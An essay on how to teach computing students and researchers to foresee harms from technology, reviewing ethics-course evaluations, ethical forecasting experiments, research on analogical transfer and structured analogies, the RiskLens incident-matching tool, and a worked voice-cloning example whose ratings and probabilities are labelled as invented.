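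Some of the students' comments suggest that the next step is not automatic. One thought that machine-learning engineers should promote good values, but added, "I'm not sure how developers may be able to do so". Another concluded from the incidents that "many of the engineers knew the risk" and had done nothing until the press took an interest. That student had noticed the difference between failing to foresee a harm and disregarding it, which is valuable to learn but does not make the next harm easier to spot.

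### Attitudes and skills

Other evaluations in computing have mostly measured attitudes too. In *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), Horton and colleagues studied short ethics modules added to ordinary computing courses at the University of Toronto. They reported that students became more interested in the ethics of technology and more confident about dealing with it. Interest and confidence may well encourage students to look for harms, but they don't ensure that students find them.

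Many courses use their own surveys, which makes it hard to compare results. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) tested a standard questionnaire that any course could use. People rate how much they agree with statements about technology, their training and their ability to deal with ethical problems. The researchers recruited two groups of computing students and professionals in the United States (474 and 464 people) through a website that pays people to answer surveys.

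They asked the second group whether they had completed a course on computing ethics or professionalism, and compared the answers with their scores. In the table, 0 means no relationship, and larger numbers mean a stronger one. The figures take account of age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person was still a student.

| Attitude | Relationship with having taken a course |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability to deal with ethical issues | 0.30 |
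| Belief that workplaces and colleagues respond to ethical concerns | 0.27 |
| Belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 |
| Belief that software engineers need training in ethics | 0.11 |
| Belief that designers should consider social justice and marginalised groups | 0.08 (not significant) |

Surprisingly, the third row shows that people who had taken a course were more likely to agree with statements such as "With enough resources, computing technologies can solve any problem". Padiyath and colleagues call this belief *techno-solutionism* and worry that courses may be presenting ethical problems as technical puzzles. A student who thinks that way might overlook harms that no change to the code can fix, such as those caused by a school using a tool badly.

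But the survey gives little support to that worry, because techno-solutionists were about as likely as anyone else to say they had noticed an ethical problem at work. They also tended to believe that workplaces respond to ethical concerns, so some of them may simply be optimists.

It is also unclear whether the courses caused any of these differences. People who choose an ethics course may already be more confident about ethics. The survey did not cover what the courses taught, so some courses may not have used past cases.

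All five outcomes in the table are attitudes. Even "personal effectiveness" is people's opinion of their own abilities, including whether they think they are better informed about ethics than their peers. Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience about their behaviour. Among the 132 people in that analysis, those who felt more effective, or who thought workplaces were more responsive, were more likely to say that they had acted on an ethical concern. This is closer to what teachers want to know, but it relies on people's memories, and the cause may run the other way, since someone who complained and got a good response would have reason to think workplaces are responsive.

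Evaluators can measure skills instead. Myyry and her co-authors, for example, examined whether ethics teaching made information systems students think in more complex ways, which requires someone to assess the students' reasoning rather than ask them to rate it. But a student can reason in complex ways, such as by weighing several points of view, without foreseeing what a system will do.

### Forecasts and decisions

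The psychologist Michael Mumford and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma came closer to measuring foresight. In a series of experiments, they and their collaborators gave people ethical problems and scored their reasoning and decisions.

In *Strategies in Forecasting Outcomes in Ethical Decision-Making* (Stenmark, Antes and colleagues, 2010), undergraduates played the main character in several such problems. They analysed what had caused each problem, predicted what might happen and decided what to do. Students who identified the most critical causes wrote better forecasts and made more ethical decisions. The number of causes they named was not related to either.

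The following year, Stenmark, Antes and colleagues (2011), in *Consequences Identification in Forecasting and Ethical Decision-Making*, looked at consequences instead of causes. They asked 104 psychology undergraduates, with an average age of 19, to imagine managing an electronics company. Each student answered eight emails about problems at work, and for each one described what they could do, predicted the consequences and explained their decision.

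Four doctoral students scored the answers after 20 hours of training. They rated each forecast for detail, complexity and attention to the critical parts of the problem. They also rated how ethical each decision was, based on concern for others' welfare, personal responsibility and respect for social obligations. The scorers agreed with each other fairly well, and much better than the people who rated harms in the Farsight study.

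*Forecasting and ethical decision-making* (Stenmark, 2013) reports a similar study with 76 undergraduates and four emails. This time, the scorers also recorded whether students thought about consequences for themselves and for others.

The table shows how these features of students' answers related to their scores. A value of 0.5 means that when a feature rose by one standard deviation, the score tended to rise by half a standard deviation, with the other features held constant. Results in brackets were not statistically significant. The bottom row comes from separate analyses.

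| Feature of the answer | Forecast quality, 2011 | Forecast quality, 2013 | Ethical decision, 2011 | Ethical decision, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consequences | 0.28 | (0.14) | (0.08) | −0.39 |
| Most critical consequences | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Consequences for other people | Not scored | 0.23 | Not scored | 0.53 |
| Consequences for oneself | Not scored | 0.32 | Not scored | (0.00) |
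| Quality of the forecast | – | – | 0.46 | 0.32 |

(The manuscript of the 2013 study prints a minus sign in front of the 0.53 for critical consequences, but Stenmark describes the relationship as positive, so this is probably a misprint.)

In both studies, students who noticed the most critical consequences made better decisions, but those who only listed more consequences did not. In the 2013 study, among students who were equally good at spotting critical consequences and effects on other people, those with longer lists tended to make less ethical decisions. The extra items may have been trivial or distracting. I would not make much of the exact figure, since these features overlap heavily and the study was small. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that a longer list of harms, such as people produce with Blip, will lead to a better decision.

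In *Looking around and looking ahead*, Fichtel, Gujar and colleagues (2022) assigned some people to forecast many outcomes and others only a few before planning what to do. They also varied how much was at stake and how far people agreed about what was right. Broad agreement did not necessarily help people decide ethically when the stakes were low or when they had not forecast extensively. So extensive forecasting may be useful in some situations, but not necessarily in all.

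The Oklahoma researchers also could not check whether forecasts were accurate, because the electronics company was imaginary. A student could predict very unlikely events and still score well for detail and complexity. The 2011 scores for forecast quality were linked to naming positive consequences but not significantly to naming negative ones, so a student who was good at spotting harm would not necessarily have scored well.

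The link between forecasts and decisions is moderately strong. In both the 2011 and 2013 studies, forecast quality accounted for about 18% of the variation in how ethical the decisions were, after allowing for motivation and some other factors. But the same panel scored the forecasts and the decisions, and students who answer one question thoughtfully probably answer the others thoughtfully too. More importantly, none of these four studies included any teaching, so they suggest what a teacher might aim for but don't show whether teaching works.

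### Changing the case

The group's later experiments did involve teaching. Researchers gave people different versions of a case, or different exercises based on it, then tested them on a new problem. They usually measured what people had learned, how ethical their decisions were, and how much they used "sensemaking" strategies for understanding a problem, such as thinking ahead to the consequences.

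*Effects of Alternative Outcome Scenarios and Structured Outcome Evaluation* (Peacock, Harkrider and colleagues, 2012) included a case about Robin, a young biologist in a laboratory that depended on drug company funding. A colleague, Jason, was getting excellent results with a protein that did nothing in her experiments, and he hinted that the funding would go to whoever produced results. Robin refused to change her data and resigned without telling the head of the laboratory why. Six months later, she heard that the laboratory had lost its funding after an investigation into fabricated data.

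Some participants then read three alternative versions. In one, Robin consulted another member of the department. In another, she told the head of the laboratory about her suspicions. In the third, the head suggested that she ask Jason for his data and examine it herself. Each version ended with the question of what Robin should do next. In a different exercise, people had to list the consequences of the original story for Robin, Jason, the head of the laboratory, the department, the university and future research paid for by drug companies.

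The test problem had a very different setting. A city councillor helping to choose a building contractor is the only person to notice that the winning bid fails one of the ten basic criteria and should have been rejected at the start.

People who had worked through the alternative versions learned less from the case, used fewer sensemaking strategies and made less ethical decisions. Listing the consequences for each party made no difference. Peacock and colleagues advise teachers who want to improve learning, sensemaking and ethical decisions to use clear, fairly simple cases with a single outcome.

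In *Case-Based Ethics Education* (2012), Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after varying two cases in an ethics course. People made better decisions after reading cases with clear, simple causes and bad outcomes. Simple cases still seem to need a description of the setting, however. In Bagdasarov and colleagues' *Case-based ethics instruction* (2013), people made more ethical decisions when the case described a workplace that gave its staff some freedom to act. A computing case might therefore explain who could have changed the design, as well as what was wrong with it.

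Some additions to a case help. Harkrider, Thiel and colleagues, in *Improving Case-Based Ethics Training with Codes of Conduct and Forecasting Content*, found that people learned more and made more ethical decisions when cases included both professional rules and forecasts. Rules presented on their own worked better with short-term forecasts, while rules included in the story worked better with long-term ones. The general benefit is easier to believe than this pattern, which is too intricate to rely on until somebody replicates it.

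Adding rules and forecasts to a case helped, while adding alternative versions did harm, even though both make the case longer. One plausible explanation is that rules and forecasts direct the reader's attention to what matters, whereas three unfinished stories leave the reader less sure what the lesson was.

Some exercises also work poorly together. In *Examining the Effects of Incremental Case Presentation and Forecasting Outcomes*, MacDougall, Harkrider and colleagues found that training was less satisfying and less effective when it both revealed a case in stages and asked students to forecast how it would end. They describe each technique as mentally demanding, so students may have had too little attention left for the case.

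Comparing cases can help, depending on the questions that go with them. In Harkrider, MacDougall and colleagues' *Structuring Case-Based Ethics Training*, people who compared cases later made more ethical decisions if they had answered loose questions rather than structured ones, because structured questions on top of a comparison gave them too much structure. People who read the cases one after another benefited from more structured questions.

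*Applying Cases to Solve Ethical Problems* (Antes and colleagues, 2012) may conflict with the earlier result on reading cases with bad outcomes. Participants thought about an ethical experience of their own before they tackled business problems. Those who applied that experience made more ethical decisions, and they applied it more when it was a good experience and they concentrated on how it had unfolded. But the two results could easily both be true, because reading about a stranger's failure is different from remembering one's own, which people may prefer not to dwell on.

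*Improving Case-Based Ethics Training* (2013), a similar paper on forecasting and the modelling of behaviour, should not count as evidence. Harkrider, MacDougall and colleagues retracted it in 2014, after the university decided that they could not use the data for research. Shane Connelly, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that about half of the consent forms were missing and that the team had made small changes to the materials without approval (*Ethics training paper retracted because data couldn’t be shared*, 2014). Nobody had accused the researchers of inventing or misreporting the results.

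### From professional conduct to technology

The problems in these experiments are mostly about professional conduct. Robin suspects that something is wrong in her laboratory, and the councillor knows that the bid broke the rules, so the hard part is deciding what to do. Researchers developing a new technology often have no such warning. Face2Face, made by Thies and colleagues, could become dangerous without anyone fabricating data or breaking a rule. Its developers needed to notice a possible harm in work that looked respectable.

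Participants in the Oklahoma studies were also told to think about consequences, whereas people at work usually think about what they are trying to build. *Side effects may include* discusses evidence that people who focus on a goal tend to neglect other relevant information.

*Side effects may include* attributes part of the problem to ordinary mental shortcuts, which would affect even people with no selfish reason to ignore a harm. So a student who can write an excellent forecast when asked may not think to write one when building an app.

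Another difference is that the participants in the 2011 and 2013 studies were psychology undergraduates, who would not know which technical obstacles were about to disappear. This may matter less than it seems, since Wise found that specific expertise did not make people's predictions about technology more accurate. But technical knowledge could help people understand a case. A programmer can see why the Therac-25 missed an operator's quick correction, and may recognise the same weakness in other software.

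A more serious problem is that the researchers tested people soon after the training, when the case was still fresh in their minds. A computing student may not design anything that could hurt people until years after the course, and these experiments don't show that the benefits last that long.

Students in a laboratory also have little to lose. Stenmark tried to pressure some of them by telling them that better answers would improve their chances of winning $50. These students felt more pressure, but their forecasts and decisions did not differ significantly from the others'. Pressure may still matter, because a study of 76 people could have missed a modest effect, and a chance of winning $50 puts far less at stake than the prospect of delaying a product or losing a job.

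The finding about critical consequences is probably the most useful for computing, because it appeared in both the 2011 and 2013 studies and makes sense in other settings. The finer details of how to present a case are much less certain. *In Case You Didn't Know* (Bagdasarov, MacDougall and colleagues, 2015), which offers recommendations for teachers, acknowledges that questions remain about the best way to construct one.

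### Building a lesson

In studies by Peacock and colleagues and by Johnson and colleagues, clear cases with one outcome produced better results. This conflicts with the advice teachers often hear, that a good case should be open to argument. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Using Cases to Teach*, for example, recommends cases that have emotional power, involve difficult choices and allow several interpretations and solutions.

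An open-ended case gives a class more to discuss, and arguing about one may teach students to listen to other people or to live with uncertainty, though the experiments did not measure either. But if the aim is for students to recognise a similar problem later, a clear case seems the better place to start. Visual CAPTCHAs would work well, because it is easy to see why they shut out blind people. Once students understood that case, they could move on to a less settled one, such as paperless voting machines.

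Teachers should choose simple cases rather than simplify complicated ones. For example, the evidence does not support the story that Facebook's algorithm divided America, although the story has the clear cause and bad outcome that Johnson and colleagues recommend, and students would probably remember it.

A course with only disasters would also mislead students, because they would never see the same features causing no harm. A teacher could put the Therac-25 and the Therac-20 side by side and ask why the same bug hurt people on only one of them. This exercise fits the finding that comparisons work best with loose questions, and it avoids the unfinished alternatives that did harm in Peacock and colleagues' experiment. Comparing cases is also the basis of *structured analogies*, a method of forecasting from similar past events.

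In a Mozilla Foundation guide for computing teachers, Vance Ricks recommends using examples from different periods, places and kinds of technology. He also advises teachers to tell students about hindsight bias. That is sensible, but Fischhoff found that telling people about the bias did little to reduce it. Students would probably learn more from making a prediction and finding out that it was wrong.

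A teacher could describe a real project up to the day of its release, without naming it. Students would write down the harms they expected and how likely each one was before reading what happened. They could not claim afterwards to have known all along, because their predictions would be on paper. MacDougall and colleagues' results suggest giving students all of the background at once, instead of asking for a new forecast after every instalment. The exercise would also measure accuracy, which neither the computing evaluations nor the Oklahoma experiments measured. A teacher could learn little about a student from one case, but with a dozen, including some projects that turned out to be harmless, the teacher could see who was raising too many false alarms.

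The forecasting studies also suggest what teachers should ask students to do. Stenmark advises teachers to encourage students to consider a large number of consequences, but in her own 2013 study, the students who listed more made less ethical decisions. A reasonable compromise is to have students list harms freely, then choose the two or three that matter most and say who would suffer them. Listing freely gives students a chance to think of unusual harms, and choosing among them makes students practise the judgement that was associated with better decisions in both studies.

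Ricks proposes that students answer eight questions about every substantial software project, perhaps before they start writing it. The questions include what else people could use the software for, and how someone could use it to hurt or control vulnerable people. Peacock and colleagues' list of consequences had no effect, but that result may not apply here, because their participants were going over a story that had already ended, while Ricks's students would be thinking about software they could still change. Eight questions may be too many, since too much structure did harm in the experiment on comparing cases. A teacher could start with the two questions above, which are the most likely to have led a face-synthesis researcher to the forums for faked celebrity nudes.

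Questions like these also remind students of side effects, which people tend to forget while concentrating on a goal. But students may come to depend on the questions. To test for this, a teacher could set an ordinary design assignment near the end of term, without mentioning harm, and see how many students bring it up themselves.

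## How can one tell whether a past case applies to a new project?

A programmer can know the Therac-25 case well and still not think of it while writing software for a lift. Psychologists use the word *transfer* for applying the lesson of one case to a new and different one. Transfer can go wrong because people don't think of a useful case or because they think of a misleading one.

### Why the useful case doesn't come to mind

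In the classic experiments, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A strong ray would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak one would not harm the tumour. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of people thought of this without help.

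In one experiment, 27 people first memorised three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. Gick and Holyoak told 12 people that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them (92%) solved the tumour problem. Of the 15 who got no such advice, only three (20%) solved it, and perhaps only one of those had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the people who failed without the advice had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

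Two other results in the same paper should worry anyone who teaches with cases. First, people who read the fortress story and were free to use it proposed fewer alternatives, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 among people who had read no story. A good analogy can narrow people's thinking as well as help it. Second, people also transferred bad ideas from one problem to the other. When people had to solve the general's problem themselves, many suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another. They were then more likely than others to suggest spreading the ray treatment out over time, which would damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

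Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, studied which cases come to mind. In their first experiment, 30 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones they were reminded of. Some of the new stories had similar characters but a different plot, such as one about an eagle who gives a sportsman her feathers and is then shot with them. Others had the same plot but different characters, such as one about a country that wins peace by selling computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed.

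The students recalled the original story 78% of the time when the new one had similar characters, but only 44% of the time when it had a similar plot. Yet when they rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, they gave pairs with similar plots 4.40 out of 5 and pairs with similar characters 2.80. So people are much better at judging whether an earlier story applies to a new one than at recalling a story that does.

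The same thing probably happens with technology. Thies and colleagues compared Face2Face to film effects, which look similar and use related methods. The people already faking nude pictures by hand were a more useful comparison, but nothing about their methods would have made a graphics researcher think of them.

### Comparing two cases

People do better if they have compared two cases. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, by Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, used the contingent contract as the lesson. This is an agreement whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. For example, a city and a power company that disagree about future oil prices can tie the price of electricity to the price of oil.

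Pairs of managers and management students spent about 20 minutes on two short cases that used a contingent contract. One was about a merchant shipping goods, and the other was about two brothers inheriting a farm. Some pairs analysed each case separately, while others looked for parallels between them. Everyone then negotiated a new deal that did not obviously resemble either case but in which such a contract would help.

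| Training | Negotiations that produced a contingent contract |
|---|---|
| Compared the two cases | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Studied the two cases separately | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| None | 50 of 213 (23%) |

Reading two good cases without comparing them was no more useful than reading none. The gap between the first two rows narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but Loewenstein and colleagues had found a larger gap in earlier studies of people who trained alone (58% against 24%). Comparison seems to work by helping people see what the cases have in common. In their written answers, pairs who compared the cases were more likely to describe the principle behind them (55% against 32%), and only 18% of the pairs who studied the cases separately mentioned the first when discussing the second. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe a similar pattern in experiments with the tumour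 problem, where people who better described what two stories had in common were more likely to solve it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

Even so, most of the negotiators who had compared the cases did not use the lesson, although they negotiated soon afterwards. The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the job, which is judging whether the analogy is a good one, because the researchers had made sure that the old solution would work on the new problem.

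### Whether analogies make forecasts more accurate

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a new course for Israeli schools. He asked each member how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man remembered that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

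Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, turned this kind of question into a procedure:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar situations as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
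4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each situation's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome on the list is closest to what happened in it.
5. The administrator derives the forecast with a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the situation with the highest rating.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary so that the experts would not recognise them. The 2004 working paper, Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gives the results for each one:

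| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts correct | Structured analogies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile takeover of a telecoms company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket's response to a sales plan | 33% | 38% | 50% |
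| Two countries' dispute over water | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Experts using structured analogies did better than unaided experts on seven of the eight conflicts. Even without the striking result for the water dispute, they would have been right 39% of the time on average, compared with 29% for unaided experts. Forecasts were right 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

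That last figure comes from only 23 forecasts. People who can think of several similar conflicts may also understand conflicts better, so asking everyone to think of two might not help as much. But experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others, so general experience does not explain the result.

In 22 cases, experts' own predictions disagreed with the analogies they had just described. The experts were right 25% of the time, while applying the rule in the final step to the same analogies would have given the right prediction 45% of the time. More elaborate rules that combined all the analogies were about 40% accurate, which was worse than relying on the closest one.

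These results are encouraging, but the effects of a new technology may be harder to forecast this way. A pay dispute is between a few parties and usually ends within months, in one of a few ways that an administrator can list in advance. A new technology can have several effects at once, over many years, and some may not be on anyone's list. If it is free software, its effects also depend on whoever downloads it. Many people have been through a strike, but few have released a tool that others went on to abuse.

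The bigger problem is selection on the outcome, because an incident database contains only cases that ended in harm. If someone takes every analogy from one, the closest will always have ended in harm, so the rule will forecast harm for every project. Green and Armstrong's experts could think of strikes that succeeded as well as strikes that failed.

### Software that looks for similar incidents

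Because people judge matches better than they find them, it makes sense to let software do the finding. The tool in *RiskLens* ranks 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC collection by their relevance to a new AI product. A language model, GPT-4o, first labels the product and each incident on eight features: the type of technology, the kind of model, the field of use, where the system runs, its scale, its users, how they interact with it and what it produces. RiskLens then calculates a score for each incident:

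ŷ = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

- ŷ is the incident's relevance score, between 0 and 1.
- Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same label for that feature, and 0 if they do not.
- Each numbered β is the weight of that feature.
- s measures how similar the text of the product description is to the text of the incident report, and βₜ is its weight.
- b is a constant that moves all the scores up or down.
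- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178. A match on this feature would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.58. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with an invented scenario that adapts it to the product.

The developers also used GPT-4o to set the weights. It rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as relevance to the context, and the developers fitted the weights to reproduce its ratings.

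The main test compared RiskLens's top five incidents for 50 products it had not seen in training with those from a simpler program based only on text similarity. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant, and was not told which program had chosen it. It picked RiskLens's incident in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, for instance, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user.

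That is clearly a better suggestion, but RiskLens learned what counts as relevant from GPT-4o, which was also used to grade its answers. One of the developers also judged 50 of the pairs, with a colleague checking the answers, and agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time. This makes it less likely that RiskLens scored well only because it had learned to match GPT-4o's judgments, though nobody outside the team judged the pairs.

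No test checked whether the products later failed in the ways RiskLens suggested. The developers tried it on 150 products collected later, but again they only asked GPT-4o which incident looked more relevant (it preferred RiskLens's choice for 128 of them). They also had 1,688 incidents added after the original collection ended in October 2024. They could have run RiskLens on the earlier products, looked for any that appeared in these later incidents, and checked whether the failures matched its warnings. There might be too few such products for a firm answer, but even a few would be better evidence of accuracy than thousands of GPT-4o's opinions.

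In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, then used RiskLens and revised the diagram if they wanted to. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, including clarity and completeness. One said that their first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents helped them justify it, but this does not show that the judgement was correct. The study had no comparison group and nobody else rated the plans, so people may have preferred their second attempt because they had spent longer on it.

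One participant complained that an incident about using data without permission might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. RiskLens's original eight features did not cover safeguards or why a system had failed. They mostly described what a system was and who used it, and similarities of that kind led the students in Gentner and colleagues' study to the wrong stories.

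The developers responded by adding 13 features, including the cause of the failure and any existing safeguards. GPT-4o then judged RiskLens's choices better in 91.4% of pairs, but the judging criteria had also changed, so the increase may not mean that RiskLens improved. In the new formula, the cause of the failure has a weight of 0.356, less than half that of the type of technology (0.791) or of where the system runs (0.839).

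A more basic weakness of adding up matches is that one difference can outweigh them all. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 would match on almost every feature, including the bug, but only the Therac-20 had the interlocks that made the bug harmless. RiskLens's developers acknowledge that recording whether a safeguard exists does not show whether it would stop a particular failure, and they leave that judgement to the user.

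### "AI is the new printing press"

Public debate often relies on much looser comparisons. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object to claims that generative AI is the new printing press, steam engine or electricity. Such comparisons convey that the change is big, but not which property of the old technology the new one shares. The printing press spread texts widely, undermined established authorities and sped up cultural change. Each of these effects would suggest a different lesson, and lawmakers who pick the wrong one may regulate the wrong thing.

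Qadri and colleagues propose asking three questions about each technology: which human activity it changes (its *site*), how it organizes that activity (its *logic*), and what technical means put that logic into practice (its *mechanism*). They compare a library catalogue with a language model. The two share a site, since people use both to find information. But a catalogue points to a source, which the reader can then examine, while a language model generates an answer from patterns across its training data.

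The answers help separate two kinds of consequence. *Structural* consequences follow from the mechanism itself. Any working printing press makes it possible to produce thousands of identical copies. *Contingent* consequences also depend on what people choose to do. The press helped split the Catholic Church, but the split also required translators and princes willing to protect them. Qadri and colleagues consider it structural that language models lose track of where a claim came from, so they doubt that adding citations afterwards can fully solve the problem.

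This distinction is useful because structural consequences are much safer to predict from a past case than contingent ones. But the distinction is sometimes hard to draw. Qadri and colleagues admit that people could disagree about whether the opacity of language models is unavoidable or exists because companies choose not to publish their training data. They also have not tested whether people who use their questions make better predictions.

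*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and argues that the comparison can be valuable even though the two technologies are very different. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. People can also learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz is right, but these benefits are mostly for people designing policies. Someone who wants to predict the effects of a particular product still needs to know which causes it shares with the older one.

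### A worked example: a voice-cloning tool

Suppose a team plans to build a tool for people who have lost their speech through illness. It would learn a person's voice from old recordings and read out whatever they type. The team wants to know whether people would misuse it. Criminals already use cloned voices in telephone scams, so this example can show how to compare cases but not whether the method works.

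The team should include at least one case that did not end in harm. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, comparing 261 cases of harm with 64 widely used AI applications and 449 case studies from industry. Such comparisons can show that a flaw matters in one setting but not in another. For example, a few errors are tolerable in a voicemail transcript but not in a court transcript. But the paper left out deliberate misuse, the main danger here, so the team would have to find its own harmless case.

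A case can also look harmless only because it is recent. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

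A reasonable choice for the voice-cloning team is the older kind of speech aid, which reads typed text aloud in a stock voice. Stephen Hawking used one for decades, and there are no known cases of anyone using these devices to impersonate people. The harmful case is the face-swapping software behind the first deepfakes. The ratings in the last row are invented.

| | Face-swapping software | Speech aid with a stock voice | Planned voice-cloning tool |
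|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Putting one person's face on another's body | Helping people who cannot speak | Helping people who cannot speak |
| Imitates a particular person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Works with material taken without consent | Yes | No | Yes, unless the team prevents it |
| People already attempting the misuse by cruder means | Makers of faked nude pictures | None known | Callers who pretend to be a relative in trouble |
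| Who can get it | Anyone | Mainly people who need it | Undecided |
| Result | Widespread abuse, mostly of women | No known pattern of impersonation | To be forecast |
| Similarity to the planned tool (invented) | 7 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 | |

Face-swapping software has the two causes that matter most, the ability to imitate a particular person and a group of people who already want to do so. The speech aid lacks both, though it would come to mind first because it has the same users and purpose as the new project. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the team would forecast misuse, the outcome of the higher-rated case.

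If the team had rated the cases by purpose, it might have given the speech aid an 8 and the face-swapping software a 3, and the same rule would have led it to forecast no misuse. The procedure cannot correct a bad rating, so the experts should write down the similarities and differences before they rate the cases.

The differences also affect what kind of misuse to expect. Most deepfake videos have been pornographic, but a voice alone is less suited to that and better suited to deceiving people over the phone, so fraud and harassment seem more likely than pornography. A hidden signal that marks the audio as synthetic could help, but only if phone companies or banks checked for it, because the people being called will not.

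Qadri and colleagues' distinction helps the team see what it can change. The tool has to be able to say things the person never said, or it would be useless to someone who has lost their speech, so the risk of faked speech is structural. The risk that a stranger uploads someone else's recordings is contingent, because the team could run the tool on its own servers and check who is asking. If it released the code instead, then like the volunteers who maintained the deepfake software, it could not stop anyone from removing a filter.

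The people the tool is for cannot read a random sentence aloud to prove that the voice is theirs, so if the team required this check, it would repeat the mistake of the visual CAPTCHA. A speech therapist could instead confirm the patient's identity and consent, but this would take longer and would exclude people who have no therapist.

The forecast therefore depends on how the team releases the tool. It might look like this, again with invented numbers:

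| Way of releasing the tool | Chance of at least one confirmed case of someone using it to impersonate a person without consent, within two years |
|---|---|
| Free download, with no checks | 85% |
| Online service that anyone can join | 60% |
| Online service through speech therapists only | 5% |

One comparison with each kind of case is too little evidence for numbers this exact. The speech aid also differs from face-swapping software both because it does not imitate anyone and because it mostly reaches people who need it, so the two cases alone cannot show how much of the protection comes from restricting access. A useful third case would be a tool that can imitate a particular person but is available only to users who have been vetted.

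## Do researchers who foresee a harm change their work?

A team that expects people to misuse its free voice-cloning download still has to decide whether to restrict it. Restricting it would take time and lose the team users, while the misuse would mostly hurt strangers. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that follows researchers through such a decision, so the evidence comes from interviews, conference papers and one university's grant programme.

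### What researchers and developers say they do

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computing researchers at ten North American universities. Half were professors and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs, and nine had released a product to the public. All 20 said it was important to consider the consequences of their work, but none did so routinely. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

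The researchers mostly thought about consequences when a form required it. Some relied on their university's institutional review board to catch problems, but these boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of what researchers learn. Grant applications often don't help much either. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) says that funders tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

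The researchers blamed the lack of an established method and the pressure to publish quickly. "I want to keep going," one said, describing the temptation not to stop and think. The Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech both offer prompts for brainstorming about a technology's effects, but none of the 20 researchers reported using such methods. These tools take time and are mostly meant for product designers, but researchers with a stronger reason to look for a method would probably have found one.

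Others thought the problem did not apply to them because they meant well or because their work was far from being a product. One said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news "probably wouldn't even have used our model". The deepfake volunteers made a similar argument when they pointed to competing programs.

Seeing a harm happen had more effect. Eighteen of the 20 researchers had seen their own work have unintended consequences, and 13 said this had influenced a later decision. Some adjusted the project or consulted experts, and three gave up a project or an idea. One changed research topics after people on Reddit raised a problem that the researcher had not considered. But even these researchers did not regularly try to foresee the effects of their work. Since seeing harm from their own work did not create that habit, reading about harm from other people's work may not either.

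In one case, foreseeing a harm was enough to stop a project. A supervisor rejected a doctoral student's idea because people could have misused it. The supervisor had the authority to refuse, and little was lost because nobody had started the work.

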